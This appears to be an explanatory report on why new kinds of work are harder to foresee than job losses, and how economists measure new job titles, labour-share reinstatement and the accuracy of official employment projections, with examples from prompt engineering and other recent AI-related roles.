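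| What a forecaster in 1990 needed to know | Typists | Web designers | Social media managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work | On every list of occupations | Possible to describe in outline | Barely imaginable as a job |
| The technology | Already in offices | Running in one laboratory | Several inventions away |
| The employers | Known | Partly guessable | Companies with customers on sites that did not exist |
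| The number of jobs | Probably fewer | Unknown | Unknown |

Forecasters may not even have words for future jobs. In *Can We Predict the Jobs & Skills Needed for the AI Era?*, Thierer (2023), of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, illustrates this with a list of the best jobs in America in 2022. Thierer found nothing resembling these jobs in Bureau of Labor Statistics reports from the 1970s and 1980s. A "Full Stack Engineer" is a programmer who builds both the part of a website that users see and the part they don't, but Thierer suggests that an economist in 1980 might have taken the title to mean a train conductor or a factory engineer.

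This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a job title can be new when much of the work is not. "Software Engineer" and "Java Developer" are both on the 2022 list, but people were already paid to write computer programs in the 1960s. A forecaster who predicted many more programmers would have been largely right about these jobs without knowing either title.

### Why people notice the losses

Lists of lost jobs are longer than lists of new tasks partly because new tasks are harder to predict. People also pay more attention to losses, partly because the people who lose jobs are easy to identify, while the gains are scattered.

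The French economist Frédéric Bastiat described a similar imbalance in his 1850 pamphlet *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*. A boy breaks a window, and the onlookers console his father by saying that broken windows keep glaziers in work. But the father pays the glazier six francs that he would have spent on something else, such as shoes. The onlookers see the glazier's gain, while the shoemaker who loses that business is, in Bastiat's words, "always kept in the background".

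Automation usually has visible losses and hidden gains, the reverse of Bastiat's broken window, so his example of the army is a closer match. When a politician proposes to discharge 100,000 soldiers and save 100 million francs, opponents ask what will become of the men and the merchants who supply them. They overlook the taxpayers, who keep the 100 million and can spend it on other people's work. Each discharged soldier loses a living that cost 1,000 francs a year, while the gain to each taxpayer is small. Bastiat takes the same view of machines in *Machinery*, where he rejects the popular complaint that they condemn millions of workers to poverty.

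Suppose an accounting firm with 2,000 small customers buys cheap software, dismisses ten clerks who cost $50,000 each and passes on the savings by cutting each customer's bill by $250 a year. The clerks know what happened to them, and the local newspaper may report it. Together the customers save $500,000 a year, enough to pay ten people, but they spend it a little at a time at hundreds of businesses, each of which needs a few more hours of somebody's work. Nobody will ever trace those hours back to the software, so some of the gains stay invisible even after they have happened.

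Bastiat assumed that the money would pay for somebody's work, though customers may spend it on things that machines make.

New work also seldom goes to the people who lost the old work. Autor and Thompson note that factory workers displaced by automation rarely became computer programmers. Typists in 1990 could have described in detail what they stood to lose, but the social media managers of 2010 were mostly children or teenagers then and had no idea they had anything to gain.

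People also tend to picture a new technology doing current work. Autor and Thompson say imagination falls short because "we fixate on what can be automated". They consider doing existing work faster and more cheaply to be useful but comparatively minor. In an example they borrow from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the ancient Greeks could have automated all their work and still had no flight, telecommunications or penicillin. A Greek might have correctly listed the tasks that machines could take over, such as ploughing, weaving and rowing, without foreseeing the work of pilots or pharmacists.

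Few farmers or factory workers in 1900 could have pictured today's economy, in which data science employs more than half as many Americans as farming, fishing and forestry occupations do. But people's past failure to imagine new jobs is no evidence that unimagined jobs will appear this time. Autor and Thompson treat the appearance of such jobs as one scenario, and consider another in which human labour loses its scarcity value altogether.

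### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. People can insure against a risk because they can work out its probability, according to Econlib's *Frank Hyneman Knight*. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down, but if records show that 3 in 1,000 burn down each year, it can insure a $200,000 house for $600 a year plus its own costs.

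Losing a job to a machine is partly a risk in this sense, because a government can use past layoffs to estimate the cost of insuring workers against it. Autor and Thompson recommend wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. An American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference, and those who qualified went back to work about three months sooner. But if AI displaced most clerks within a few years, past layoffs would be a poor guide to the cost of insurance. Job losses therefore involve Knightian uncertainty too, and Autor and Thompson apply the term to the whole effect of AI on work.

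New tasks are also harder to foresee because forecasters cannot assign a probability to a task they have not thought of, just as they cannot assign probabilities to the faces of a die without knowing how many it has. In 1990, most forecasters had not thought of web design, so they could not even judge it unlikely.

Forecasters can still give probabilities for new work as a whole. They could estimate, for example, the chance that at least 2% of workers in 2036 will be in occupations that no current list includes. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a statistical method for a similar problem. If a biologist catches 1,000 insects, and 30 of them belong to species that turned up only once, the chance that the next insect will be of a species not yet caught is about 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The biologist can estimate this without being able to describe any of the undiscovered species.

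The method assumes that the next insect comes from the same forest as the others. An economist who projects the past rate of new work into the future makes a similar assumption, which could fail if AI speeds up invention or does the new tasks itself.

### A difference of degree

The difference is arguably one of degree, since job losses are uncertain too and some features of new work are fairly predictable. Everyone who will be over 80 in 2045 is already about 60 or older, so forecasters can be fairly confident that rich countries will need more care for old people. New technologies also need people to install and repair them, at least at first, so some new work will probably appear close to whatever firms are investing in.

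The objection is correct, but these predictions are less informative about new tasks than they appear. Most of the extra care will be work that people already do, such as helping someone to wash and dress. Autor and Thompson distinguish new work from more of the same work, because new work requires expertise that is not already abundant. A forecast of two million more care workers could be accurate even if no new tasks appeared.

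Autor and Thompson suggest that new work might involve guiding AI systems, interpreting their output for particular situations and deciding which problems they should solve. These are sensible guesses, but they are based on imagining people working with today's systems. Such work may not last. In chess, people could improve on a computer's play only briefly.

A forecast can be badly distorted even if new work is only harder to foresee than job losses, not impossible. Suppose that over ten years 100 occupations shrink sharply and 100 new ones of the same size appear. If forecasters identify 60 of the shrinking occupations and 10 of the new ones, they will list six losses for every gain, although the true numbers are equal. If only 20 new occupations were going to appear and forecasters again identified a tenth of them, they would list 60 losses and 2 gains. To estimate the true balance, a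 reader would have to know what fraction of new work forecasters usually identify, and the only way to find out is to compare old forecasts with what happened.

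## How new work is measured once it exists

Judging old forecasts of new work requires a way to count the new work that appeared. Economists have two main methods. One counts job titles that are new to an official list, which shows what the new work is and roughly how many people do it. The other attributes to new tasks any rise in labour's share of income that wages and the cost of capital cannot explain. This gives an estimate of how much new tasks have helped workers, but does not identify the tasks.

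### New titles in the Census index

In the US census and its annual companion survey, people describe their jobs in their own words. Coders at the Census Bureau assign each answer to one of several hundred occupations, using an alphabetical index of about 35,000 more detailed titles. When coders repeatedly see a description that fits none of these titles, they tell their managers, who decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. Economists compare successive editions of the index to find new titles.

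The 1950 edition added "Airplane designer" and "Tattooer", and the 1990 edition added "Conference planner". "Technician, fingernail" and "Artificial intelligence specialist" were added in 2000, and "Cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

A job title can enter the census index long after the work begins. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in the next one, but the index did not list airplane designers until four decades later. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usual delay by counting how often each title appeared in English-language books. The typical new title entered the index in about the decade when its use in books peaked, or the decade before. The index therefore adds most jobs as they become common, much later than when someone first does them.

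Comparing editions also takes judgment, because the Bureau doesn't mark its additions and often rewords old titles. Autor and colleagues matched the lists by computer and then checked them by hand. They did not count "Software applications developer" as new, for example, because "Software developer" was already there.

The Bureau does not systematically delete titles that have died out, because someone may report one again. The index therefore records gains and almost no losses, unlike forecasts, which identify losses more easily. The index cannot show whether new work has made up for the work that disappeared.

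### From titles to workers

The Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so the economist Jeffrey Lin assumed that workers are spread evenly over the titles in their occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, his method counts 5% of its workers as doing new work. Lin gives an extreme case in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, a 2009 working paper that a journal published in 2011. In 2000, 29 of the 30 titles for network systems and data communication analysts were new, including web designer and chat-room host, so the method counts nearly everyone in that occupation as doing new work.

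Lin estimated that 8.5% of workers in 1980 did work that was not on the official list in 1965. In 1990, 8.2% did work that was new since 1977, and in 2000, 4.4% did work that was new since 1990. These figures don't show that new work was becoming less common, because they cover periods of different lengths and come from two different lists.

Autor and colleagues applied the method to the Census index for 1940 to 2018. They estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 held job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work.

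A fairer reading is that most Americans now work in specialisms that were rare or absent in 1940, not that most do something nobody did then. Autor and colleagues point out that new work is often a new specialism within an old activity, such as that of solar electricians, or a niche that has grown large enough to notice, such as nail care.

Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, most has been in highly paid professional jobs, with a smaller share in low-paid services. This change affected workers without a college education most, because the new work open to them moved from factories and offices to personal and health services.

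Acemoglu and Restrepo used Lin's counts in their 2016 paper to estimate how much new work contributes to job growth. Occupations where the share of new titles was 10 percentage points higher at the start of a decade grew about 5% faster over that decade. Total employment grew by 17.5% between 1980 and 2007, and the extra growth of occupations with new titles accounts for about half of that. This does not show that new titles caused half of the growth, because the Bureau adds a title only when enough people report it, so a growing occupation is more likely to get one. Some people in those occupations would also have found other jobs without the new work.

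### Which inventions come with new titles

To find out where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with each occupation's titles and with its tasks as listed in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. They classed a patent as augmenting an occupation if it resembled the titles, which describe what the workers produce, and as automating it if it resembled the tasks, which describe what the workers do. For instance, a 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails augments personal appearance workers, and a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat automates laundry work.

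The same patent can create new work for some people and automate the work of others. For example, a patent for storing confidential information gives computer scientists something new to build and automates the work of billing clerks.

Occupations with 10% more augmenting patents gained about 2% more new titles over a decade. Because growing demand could cause both, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents from twenty years earlier to isolate changes in invention that later demand could not have caused. They conclude that augmenting inventions create new work. New titles also add words to the index, which could by itself match more patents to an occupation, but the results were similar when they removed those titles.

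Autor and colleagues write in their abstract that inventions that automate tasks slow the emergence of new work. Their estimates support the weaker claim that automation doesn't bring new work to the occupation it automates. Occupations with more automating patents gain more new job titles, but they usually have more augmenting patents too. After accounting for augmenting patents, the remaining link between automating patents and new titles is small enough to be chance. One estimate for 1980 to 2018 does show automation slowing new titles, but when the comparison is between similar occupations, it shrinks by more than half and could also be chance.

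Falling demand more clearly slows the creation of new work. Occupations that lost business to Chinese imports gained fewer new titles, even after allowing for the jobs they lost. Rising demand has the opposite effect, and changes in the age of the population help explain the new titles in care and personal services.

There is stronger evidence that augmenting and automating inventions affect employment differently. In the estimates based on earlier breakthroughs, 10% more exposure to augmenting patents raised an occupation's employment by about 0.36% over a decade, while 10% more exposure to automating patents lowered it by about 0.42%.

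The link between invention and new titles has also weakened. A 10% increase in augmenting patents came with 2.6% more new titles per decade before 1980, but only 1.4% more afterwards.

### Counting the people themselves

The assumption that workers spread evenly across titles is doubtful, because a title recently added to the index has had little time to attract people. Autor and colleagues avoided this assumption in their 2026 study by obtaining confidential written answers from about 18 million workers surveyed in 2011 and from 2014 to 2023, and matching each answer to the most similar title in the same occupation.

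They found that 18.3% of workers held titles that the Bureau had added since 1970. The older method gives 32.8% for the same workers, or about one in three. The size of the error varies a great deal between occupations:

| Occupations | Workers in new titles, older method | Workers in new titles, direct count |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 45% | 7% |
| Transportation | 25% | 7% |
| Professionals | 33% | 18% |
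| Managers | 30% | 21% |
| Technicians | 39% | 39% |
| Health services | 43% | 54% |
| All | 33% | 18% |

The Bureau has added many titles in sales since 1970, but few salespeople hold them. In health services, the new titles have more workers per title than the old ones.

The 60% in the 2024 study and the 18.3% in the 2026 study are compatible. The 60% covers titles added since 1940, while the 18.3% covers only those added since 1970. Starting in 1970 lowers the older method's figure from 60% to 33%, and counting people instead of titles lowers it further to 18.3%.

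If a third of titles are new but hold only 18% of workers, the average new title has a bit less than half as many workers as the average old one. Applying the same ratio to titles added since 1940 would lower the 60% to about 41%. That is probably too low, because titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had much longer to gain workers. No direct count exists, because the Bureau changed its occupation codes so much in the 1970s that researchers cannot match today's answers to titles from 1970 or earlier.

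The 18.3% figure may be too low because Autor and colleagues count an answer as old work unless it closely resembles a new title. A wind-turbine technician who writes only "technician" would probably be counted as doing old work.

The direct count also gives a rough idea of how quickly people move into new work. In 1950, 7.2% of workers held titles that were new since 1930. At that rate, 18% would hold new titles after five decades, which is almost exactly the share in titles that are new over the five decades since 1970. The comparison is only rough because workers don't move into new titles at a steady rate, but it gives no sign that the pace has changed much.

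### What new work pays

Workers with new job titles earn 15.6 log points (about 17%) more than other workers. Much of that gap exists because new titles are common in occupations that already pay well. Among people in the same detailed occupation, the gap falls to 2.7 points. Adjusting for education, age and other personal characteristics, as well as industry and county, reduces it to 1.8 points, or about $1,100 a year on a salary of $60,000.

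The average combines two kinds of new work with very different earnings premiums. Autor and colleagues used a language model to separate the new job titles created by technology from the rest. With full controls, workers in the technology-created titles earned 3.8 log points more than workers in old titles, while workers in the other new titles earned only 1.0 more.

Newer titles also pay better than older ones:

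| When the title entered the index | Pay compared with titles that existed by 1970, log points |
|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +4.7 |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 |

Autor and colleagues think new jobs pay a premium because few people have the necessary expertise at first, and that the premium fades as others learn it. The premium is smaller for older titles among both technology-related and other jobs, which fits this explanation better than the possibility that the jobs that appeared after 2000 were simply better. Without that comparison, the figures would fit either explanation.

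Another possibility is that new work attracts people who would have earned more anyway. To test this, Autor and colleagues followed 1.8 million workers from the 1940 to the 1950 census. Those who had held a new title in 1940 earned about 1 log point more in 1950 than similar workers, whether or not they still held one. After controlling for 1940 earnings, the difference fell to 0.7 log points and was only marginally significant. This is weak evidence that people learn something valuable in new work, and selection could still explain a good part of the premium.

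### A wartime test of demand

Autor and colleagues compared counties where the American government paid for large factories during the Second World War with counties where it did not. In 1940, before the factories were built, the two groups had practically the same share of workers in new job titles. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with factories, and 0.6 points higher within manufacturing. Nearly all of the difference was in technology-related titles.

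The effect is modest compared with the 7.2% of all workers who held new titles in 1950, but there is good evidence that the factories caused it. People who already lived in those counties in 1940 were more likely to move into new work, so existing residents accounted for much of the difference.

### What the index misses

The Bureau last updated the index in 2018, so the direct count includes no title that appeared after that year, although it covers people surveyed as late as 2023. Someone who started a kind of job that first appeared in 2022 would count under the closest older title.

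The Bureau's priorities also affect the figures. It added few titles in 1990 and 2010, which Autor and colleagues attribute to administrative choices rather than a shortage of new work. They had to merge those editions with later ones. They suggest that researchers could spot new jobs sooner by looking for new phrases in the answers instead of waiting for the Bureau to approve a title.

A more basic limit is that the index tracks job titles rather than tasks, and many new tasks go to people whose titles stay the same. If a bookkeeping clerk starts spending two hours a day checking the work of an AI system, the clerk will probably still write "bookkeeper" on the survey form, and the index will not capture the new task. A new title can also reflect a change in how people describe a job more than in what they do.

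### Inferring new tasks from the labour share

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 paper avoids titles altogether. It starts from the amount that American employers pay all their workers, divided by the population, and splits its growth into four parts:

- The productivity effect is the growth of output per person.
- The composition effect comes from shifts between industries, as when the economy moved out of farming.
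- The substitution effect is the change in each industry's labour share that the task model's formula predicts from wages and the cost of capital.
- The remainder is whatever change in the labour share the formula cannot explain. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute it to machines taking over tasks or people gaining new ones.

In the earlier example, labour became 10% more expensive relative to capital, and its share of income rose from 60% to about 60.5%. If the share in such an industry falls to 57% instead, the method attributes the missing 3.5 points to automation. If it rises to 62%, the method attributes the extra 1.5 points to new tasks.

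Acemoglu and Restrepo measured changes in labour's share of income in 43 industries between 1947 and 1987 and 61 industries between 1987 and 2017. They added up the unexplained falls to get the displacement effect and the unexplained rises to get the reinstatement effect.

| Effect on total pay per person, % a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total pay per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
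| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the first period, total pay grew about as fast as output. In the second, displacement was twice as strong as reinstatement, and the gap between them lowered total pay by about 10% over the thirty years. In manufacturing alone, displacement lowered it by about 30%.

The table also shows that slower productivity growth reduced pay growth more than the shift in tasks did. Annual growth in total pay fell by about 1.2 percentage points. Slower productivity growth accounts for roughly 0.9 of that and the worse balance between displacement and reinstatement for about 0.3. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the two are connected, because new tasks raise productivity, so creating fewer of them would slow productivity growth.

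#### One effect at a time

The method measures only the net change in an industry's labour share. To separate displacement from reinstatement, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that in any five-year period an industry either automates or creates new tasks, but not both. This follows from a version of their model in which firms pursue whichever kind of invention is more profitable at the time.

The method makes the strong assumption that an industry does not automate tasks and create new ones at the same time. If a bank automates enough tasks to cut its labour share by 3 points and creates enough new ones to add 2, the method records a displacement of 1 point and no reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that their estimates of displacement and reinstatement are both too low if industries automate and create tasks at once, which seems likely in industries this broad.

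Errors in the data bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Suppose an industry's true labour share never changes, but measurement errors make it appear to rise in some periods and fall in others. The method would count the false rises as reinstatement and the false falls as displacement, in about equal amounts. Acemoglu and Restrepo average over five years to limit this. Even so, the near balance of 0.48% and 0.47% is less striking than it looks, because noise alone would also produce a balance.

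#### What else the remainder contains

Any change in the labour share that does not come through measured wages and capital costs ends up in the remainder. If a few large firms gain the power to raise prices, their profits rise, the labour share falls, and the method records displacement even though no machine has taken over a task. If employers lose some of their power to hold pay down, the labour share may rise, which can look like the effect of new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their method does not account for either kind of market power.

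When a firm moves its assembly work to another country, its American workers lose those tasks just as they would to a robot, and the loss appears in the remainder. Acemoglu and Restrepo found larger unexplained falls in industries that moved more work abroad, but controlling for this barely changed the link between the falls and automation.

Between 1987 and 2017, the remainder was less favourable to labour in industries with more robots, more routine jobs or more factories using automated equipment, and more favourable in industries with more signs of new work, including Lin's new titles and O*NET's emerging tasks. This pattern is the best evidence that the remainder reflects real changes in tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo made no such check for 1947 to 1987, so their figures for that period depend more on the model.

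The two methods loosely agree that new work has helped workers less in recent decades. The 2024 study found that augmenting inventions came with fewer new titles after 1980, and the labour-share method showed weaker reinstatement after 1987. The direct count, however, suggests that people have moved into new titles at about the same pace as before. These results are compatible if recent new work has raised labour's share of income less than earlier new work did, but neither method tests that.

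### New tasks since generative AI

The index stops in 2018 and Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates stop in 2017, so neither includes any work that generative AI has created. To measure that work, researchers have to ask workers or read job advertisements.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers twice, in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The surveys covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations with high exposure to AI. About 8.4% of the workers had new tasks because of AI chatbots, including some who did not use the chatbots themselves. Teachers, for example, had begun to check whether pupils had used ChatGPT for homework. Other workers wrote instructions for the systems or reviewed their output.

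This is direct evidence that AI creates tasks for people within two years of its arrival. The title count would miss these tasks if the workers kept their old job titles, as all of them could have.

The 8.4% figure is much weaker evidence of reinstatement, because it is a share of workers, and the new tasks may take up little of their time. If each of them spent one hour of a 37-hour week on the new tasks, those tasks would make up about 0.2% of all hours worked. Some of the tasks also differ from those in the model, where firms adopt a new task because it produces more for the money. A teacher who checks homework for AI writing is dealing with a problem that AI caused, and the pupils learn no more than before.

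Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average and had no significant effect on pay or recorded hours in any occupation studied. The surveys predate much more capable systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves, so they provide little evidence of how many new tasks people have now or whether people will keep those tasks.

Job advertisements are more up to date, and researchers can search them for titles that no official list includes. In *Prompt Engineer*, An Vu and Jonas Oppenlaender (2025) searched 20,662 LinkedIn advertisements for one of the best-known new titles, that of the prompt engineer, who writes and tests instructions for AI models. They found 72 such positions, or about one in 290. The title attracted a lot of attention for so few jobs, although many more people may write such instructions as a small part of other work.

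Job advertisements show whom firms want to hire but not how many people do the work, and a firm may give an ordinary job a fashionable title. Lambert and Schindler used advertisements to study how much firms hire, which doesn't show which tasks are new. Advertisements also miss cases like the Danish teachers', because a school can give its existing staff new tasks without advertising a post.

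## Attempts to forecast new occupations

Every year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment ten years ahead in about 830 existing occupations. Futurists, consultants and magazines have also predicted jobs that hardly anyone did at the time. Some of those predictions are now old enough to check.

### How the Bureau projects employment

BLS's *Employment Projections*, a chapter of its methods handbook, describes six steps. Analysts estimate how many people will want to work, how much the economy will produce, what buyers will want, how much each industry will have to supply, and how many workers it will need. In the sixth step, they divide each industry's workers among occupations.

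Suppose an industry employs a million people and 2% of them, or 20,000, are bookkeeping clerks. If analysts expect employment in the industry to grow by 10% and software to cut the clerks' share to 1.5%, they project 16,500 clerks. The shares have to add up to 100%, so the analysts assign the other half a percentage point to other occupations on their list. If some of those workers end up doing a kind of work that nobody does yet, the analysts will have counted them in an existing occupation.

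Analysts can raise or lower an occupation's share only if it has a starting value, which usually comes from a survey of employers, so they cannot do this for an occupation that nobody has counted. The handbook names five reasons for changing a share: changes in what an industry produces, who employs the workers, how productive they are, which occupation does a task, and whether people or machines do it (automation). New tasks have no category of their own, though a change in what an industry produces could bring some in.

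The Bureau's model of the economy also assumes full employment in the final year, so the projected total number of jobs depends mainly on how many people want to work. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) shows the United States adding 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035. This is not evidence that AI will leave enough work for everyone, because the model assumes full employment.

### AI in the official projections

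The 2025–35 projections include both losses and gains from AI, but all the gains are in occupations that already have a name. Office and administrative support loses 752,100 jobs, more than any other group. The number of data scientists grows by 34.6%, and the industry that runs computing infrastructure gains 120,400 jobs. Utilities gain 58,800 jobs, partly because AI uses so much electricity.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes that technology will advance at about its past pace, and it adjusts for a new technology only where there is convincing evidence. Its August 2026 factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, acknowledges that AI might speed up technological progress. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes the method as "not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change".

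They give two examples of the Bureau's caution. In the 2010s it ignored speculation about driverless lorries, and the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. In 2004 it did adjust for digital cameras and projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% over ten years, but it fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800.

It is sensible for an agency whose figures guide students' choice of career to require convincing evidence, but this makes its forecasts more likely to include job losses than new work. In 2004 digital cameras were already in the shops, and analysts could see whose work they replaced. There is no such evidence for an occupation that has not started.

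The Bureau's research also begins with threatened jobs. According to BLS slides, staff used exposure scores to choose which occupations to study for effects of AI. In August 2026 the Bureau published its own ranking, which combines five sources and sorts 831 occupations into four levels of exposure. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* states that a category is not a forecast of growth or decline. Three of the five sources assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

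Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. This is consistent with the expected losses, but a single year is only weak early evidence.

### How accurate the official projections have been

Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, compared four sets of detailed projections with what happened. The average error is the average gap between projected and actual employment in an occupation.

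| Projection | Occupations projected | Occupations Rosenthal could check | Average error | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 162 | 76 | 20.8% | 84% |
| 1970–80 | 160 | 64 | 22.4% | 78% |
| 1980–90 | 687 | 132 | 21.1% | 81% |
| 1984–95 | 500 | 348 | 24.0% | 72% |

Better data and models did not make the projections more accurate. Errors were largest in small occupations, at around 30% for those with fewer than 50,000 workers in the first two sets, compared with 10–11% for those with more than 600,000. New occupations start small, so projections for them are likely to be poor even once they are on the list.

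Rosenthal could check only 132 of the 687 projections for 1990, because statisticians had changed the classification so much during the 1980s that the other 555 had nothing to be compared with. Statisticians tend to revise the list where work has changed, so this kind of evaluation leaves out much of the new work and never counts BLS's failure to foresee it as an error. Projections from the 1990s, for example, had no row for web developers or data scientists. Web developers got their own entry in the 2010 classification, and BLS counted 127,070 of them in May 2015. Data scientists got theirs in 2018, and BLS counted 105,980 in May 2021.

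The Bureau used to be bad at forecasting losses too, because it expected far too few occupations to decline. It projected the wrong direction for 96 occupations between 1984 and 1995, and 80 of those shrank when it had expected them to grow. It had projected a decline for only 39 of 500 occupations, which Rosenthal attributes to an apparent reluctance to project declines. In the 1996–2006 projections, it expected 125 occupations to decline. As late as 2010, it projected 7% growth for telemarketers, whose number then fell by almost half.

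BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, published in April 2026, covers 2014–24. The Bureau correctly projected growth or decline for 86% of broad occupational groups (19 of 22). Only four groups declined, so a forecast of growth for all 22 would have been right for 18.

The evaluation also compares the Bureau's projections with a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. The errors in the Bureau's shares for detailed occupations add up to 19.6 percentage points, about 7% less than the naive forecast's 21.1. These totals count each misplaced job twice, once in the occupation where it is missing and once where it is surplus, so the Bureau misplaced about 9.8% of jobs and the naive forecast about 10.6%. The Bureau's projections improved most on the naive forecast for office support workers, production workers and healthcare practitioners such as nurses,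 where analysts could already see the effects of automation or an ageing population. For healthcare support workers, the naive forecast was much closer than the Bureau's.

Thierer considers the same projections too gloomy, because the Bureau expected manufacturing to lose 814,000 jobs, whereas the sector added 620,000 between 2011 and 2021. But the projection covered a different decade, and some of the gain came before it began. The Bureau's error in projecting production occupations' share of jobs was 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.84 for the naive forecast.

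Older evaluations were no more favourable. Over two ten-year periods that ended soon after the 2007–09 recession, BLS correctly predicted which occupations would grow faster than the whole economy 57% of the time in one period and, as it reported separately, 58% in the other. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that the Bureau usually gets the direction right but underestimates the change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The photographic workers fit this pattern. Heppner's most dramatic case is data scientists, whose number grew by 553% when the Bureau had projected 23%. That figure is less reliable because data scientists had no category of their own before 2018, so it depends on which older category is used in its place.

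### Lists of future jobs

In May 2000 *Time* magazine published a list of ten jobs that it expected to be the hottest of the coming decades. They turned out unevenly:

| Predicted job | By 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data miner | Common, mostly under the title of data scientist |
| Tissue engineer, gene programmer | Real work, mostly in research and under other titles |
| Knowledge engineer, who turns people's expertise into software | Partly right: AI companies pay professionals to write and grade training examples |
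| Turing tester, who checks whether a machine can pass for a person | Partly right: people test how AI systems converse |
| Narrowcaster, who tailors media to each viewer | The task exists, but software does most of it |
| Remote repairer of household appliances, virtual-reality actor, "pharmer" of drug-producing crops and animals, monitor of genetically modified food | Few or none |

Counted generously, the forecasts include one clear success, five partial successes and four failures. The narrowcaster is the most instructive case, because the forecast was right about the new task but wrong to assume that people would do it. The successes extended work that had already begun. Companies were mining data in the 1990s, and "knowledge engineer" was a job title in the 1980s.

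*Time* also listed jobs that would disappear, including teachers, lorry drivers, estate agents, orthodontists and prison guards. All of these jobs still exist, and teaching and lorry driving are still among the largest occupations. Printers and stenographers, also on the list, have declined. The predictions of job losses were therefore no better than the predictions of new jobs. The writers were mostly guessing about technology that nobody had built, such as roads that would drive the lorries.

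In 2010 the British consultancy Fast Future published *The Shape of Jobs to Come*, a forecast to 2030. The twenty jobs it highlighted again included pharmers and narrowcasters. Among the others, quarantine enforcers existed for a while during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many engineers now develop alternative vehicles, but memory-augmentation surgeons and weather-modification police have not appeared. The list did not include drivers who find passengers through an app, although Uber began carrying passengers that same year.

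### Two famous percentages

In 2016 the World Economic Forum, citing an online video, repeated a "popular estimate" that 65% of children entering primary school would work in types of job that did not exist yet. The figure had spread widely after Cathy Davidson, an American professor, used it in her 2011 book *Now You See It*. In 2017 the BBC radio programme *More or Less* tried to trace it and found no study behind it. Davidson had by then stopped using it.

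The number is also much too high. Autor and colleagues' direct count put 18.3% of American workers in job titles added since 1970. If people move into new titles as quickly as they did between 1930 and 1950, about 13% of workers will hold titles less than 35 years old, a fifth of the claimed share. Thierer quotes a similar figure from an MIT report, that 63% of jobs in 2018 were in titles that did not exist in 1940, but it covers 78 years, far longer than a career, and comes from the older, less reliable way of counting.

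The 85% claim comes from a workshop that the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, held for Dell Technologies in 2017. The roughly twenty experts who took part estimated, from their own impressions, that around 85% of the jobs that "today's learners" would do in 2030 had not been invented. People who repeated the figure often applied it to all jobs in 2030, which would require about 145 million American jobs to be of a kind unknown in 2017. Even the original version would require young people to be in new work at several times the highest rate economists have measured, so it will almost certainly prove wrong.

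### Prompt engineers and forward deployed engineers

Prompt engineer was the most famous new job of 2023, when Anthropic advertised a post paying up to $335,000. Vu and Oppenlaender searched LinkedIn and found few such posts, and interest soon faded. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that searches for the title on the job site Indeed rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 in April 2023, then fell back to 20 or 30. In a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers, the job ranked second from last among the new roles companies were considering.

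AI models became better at guessing what people meant and at improving prompts themselves, and companies taught ordinary staff to write the prompts that were still needed. A forecast in 2023 that many people would write instructions for AI was right, but the task did not become a large occupation. Machines took over part of it within about two years, compared with 30 years in the earlier example.

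The forward deployed engineer, who works inside a customer's organisation to fit software to its operations, drew attention next. In a talk reported by Vereckey (2026) for MIT Sloan, Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, gave the role as an example of a job created by AI. The *Financial Times* reported, using Indeed data, that monthly advertisements for the title rose by more than 800% between January and September 2025.

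AI probably caused most of that growth, but it did not create the occupation. The software company Palantir had used the title for more than a decade, and IBM's systems engineers were doing similar work at customers' offices in the 1960s. A forecaster in 2020 could have found the job on Palantir's careers page, but it would have been hard to guess that other companies would want it. The occupation is still small, because its ninefold rise started from a small base, and it might shrink again if AI systems become able to install themselves.

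### The World Economic Forum's job counts

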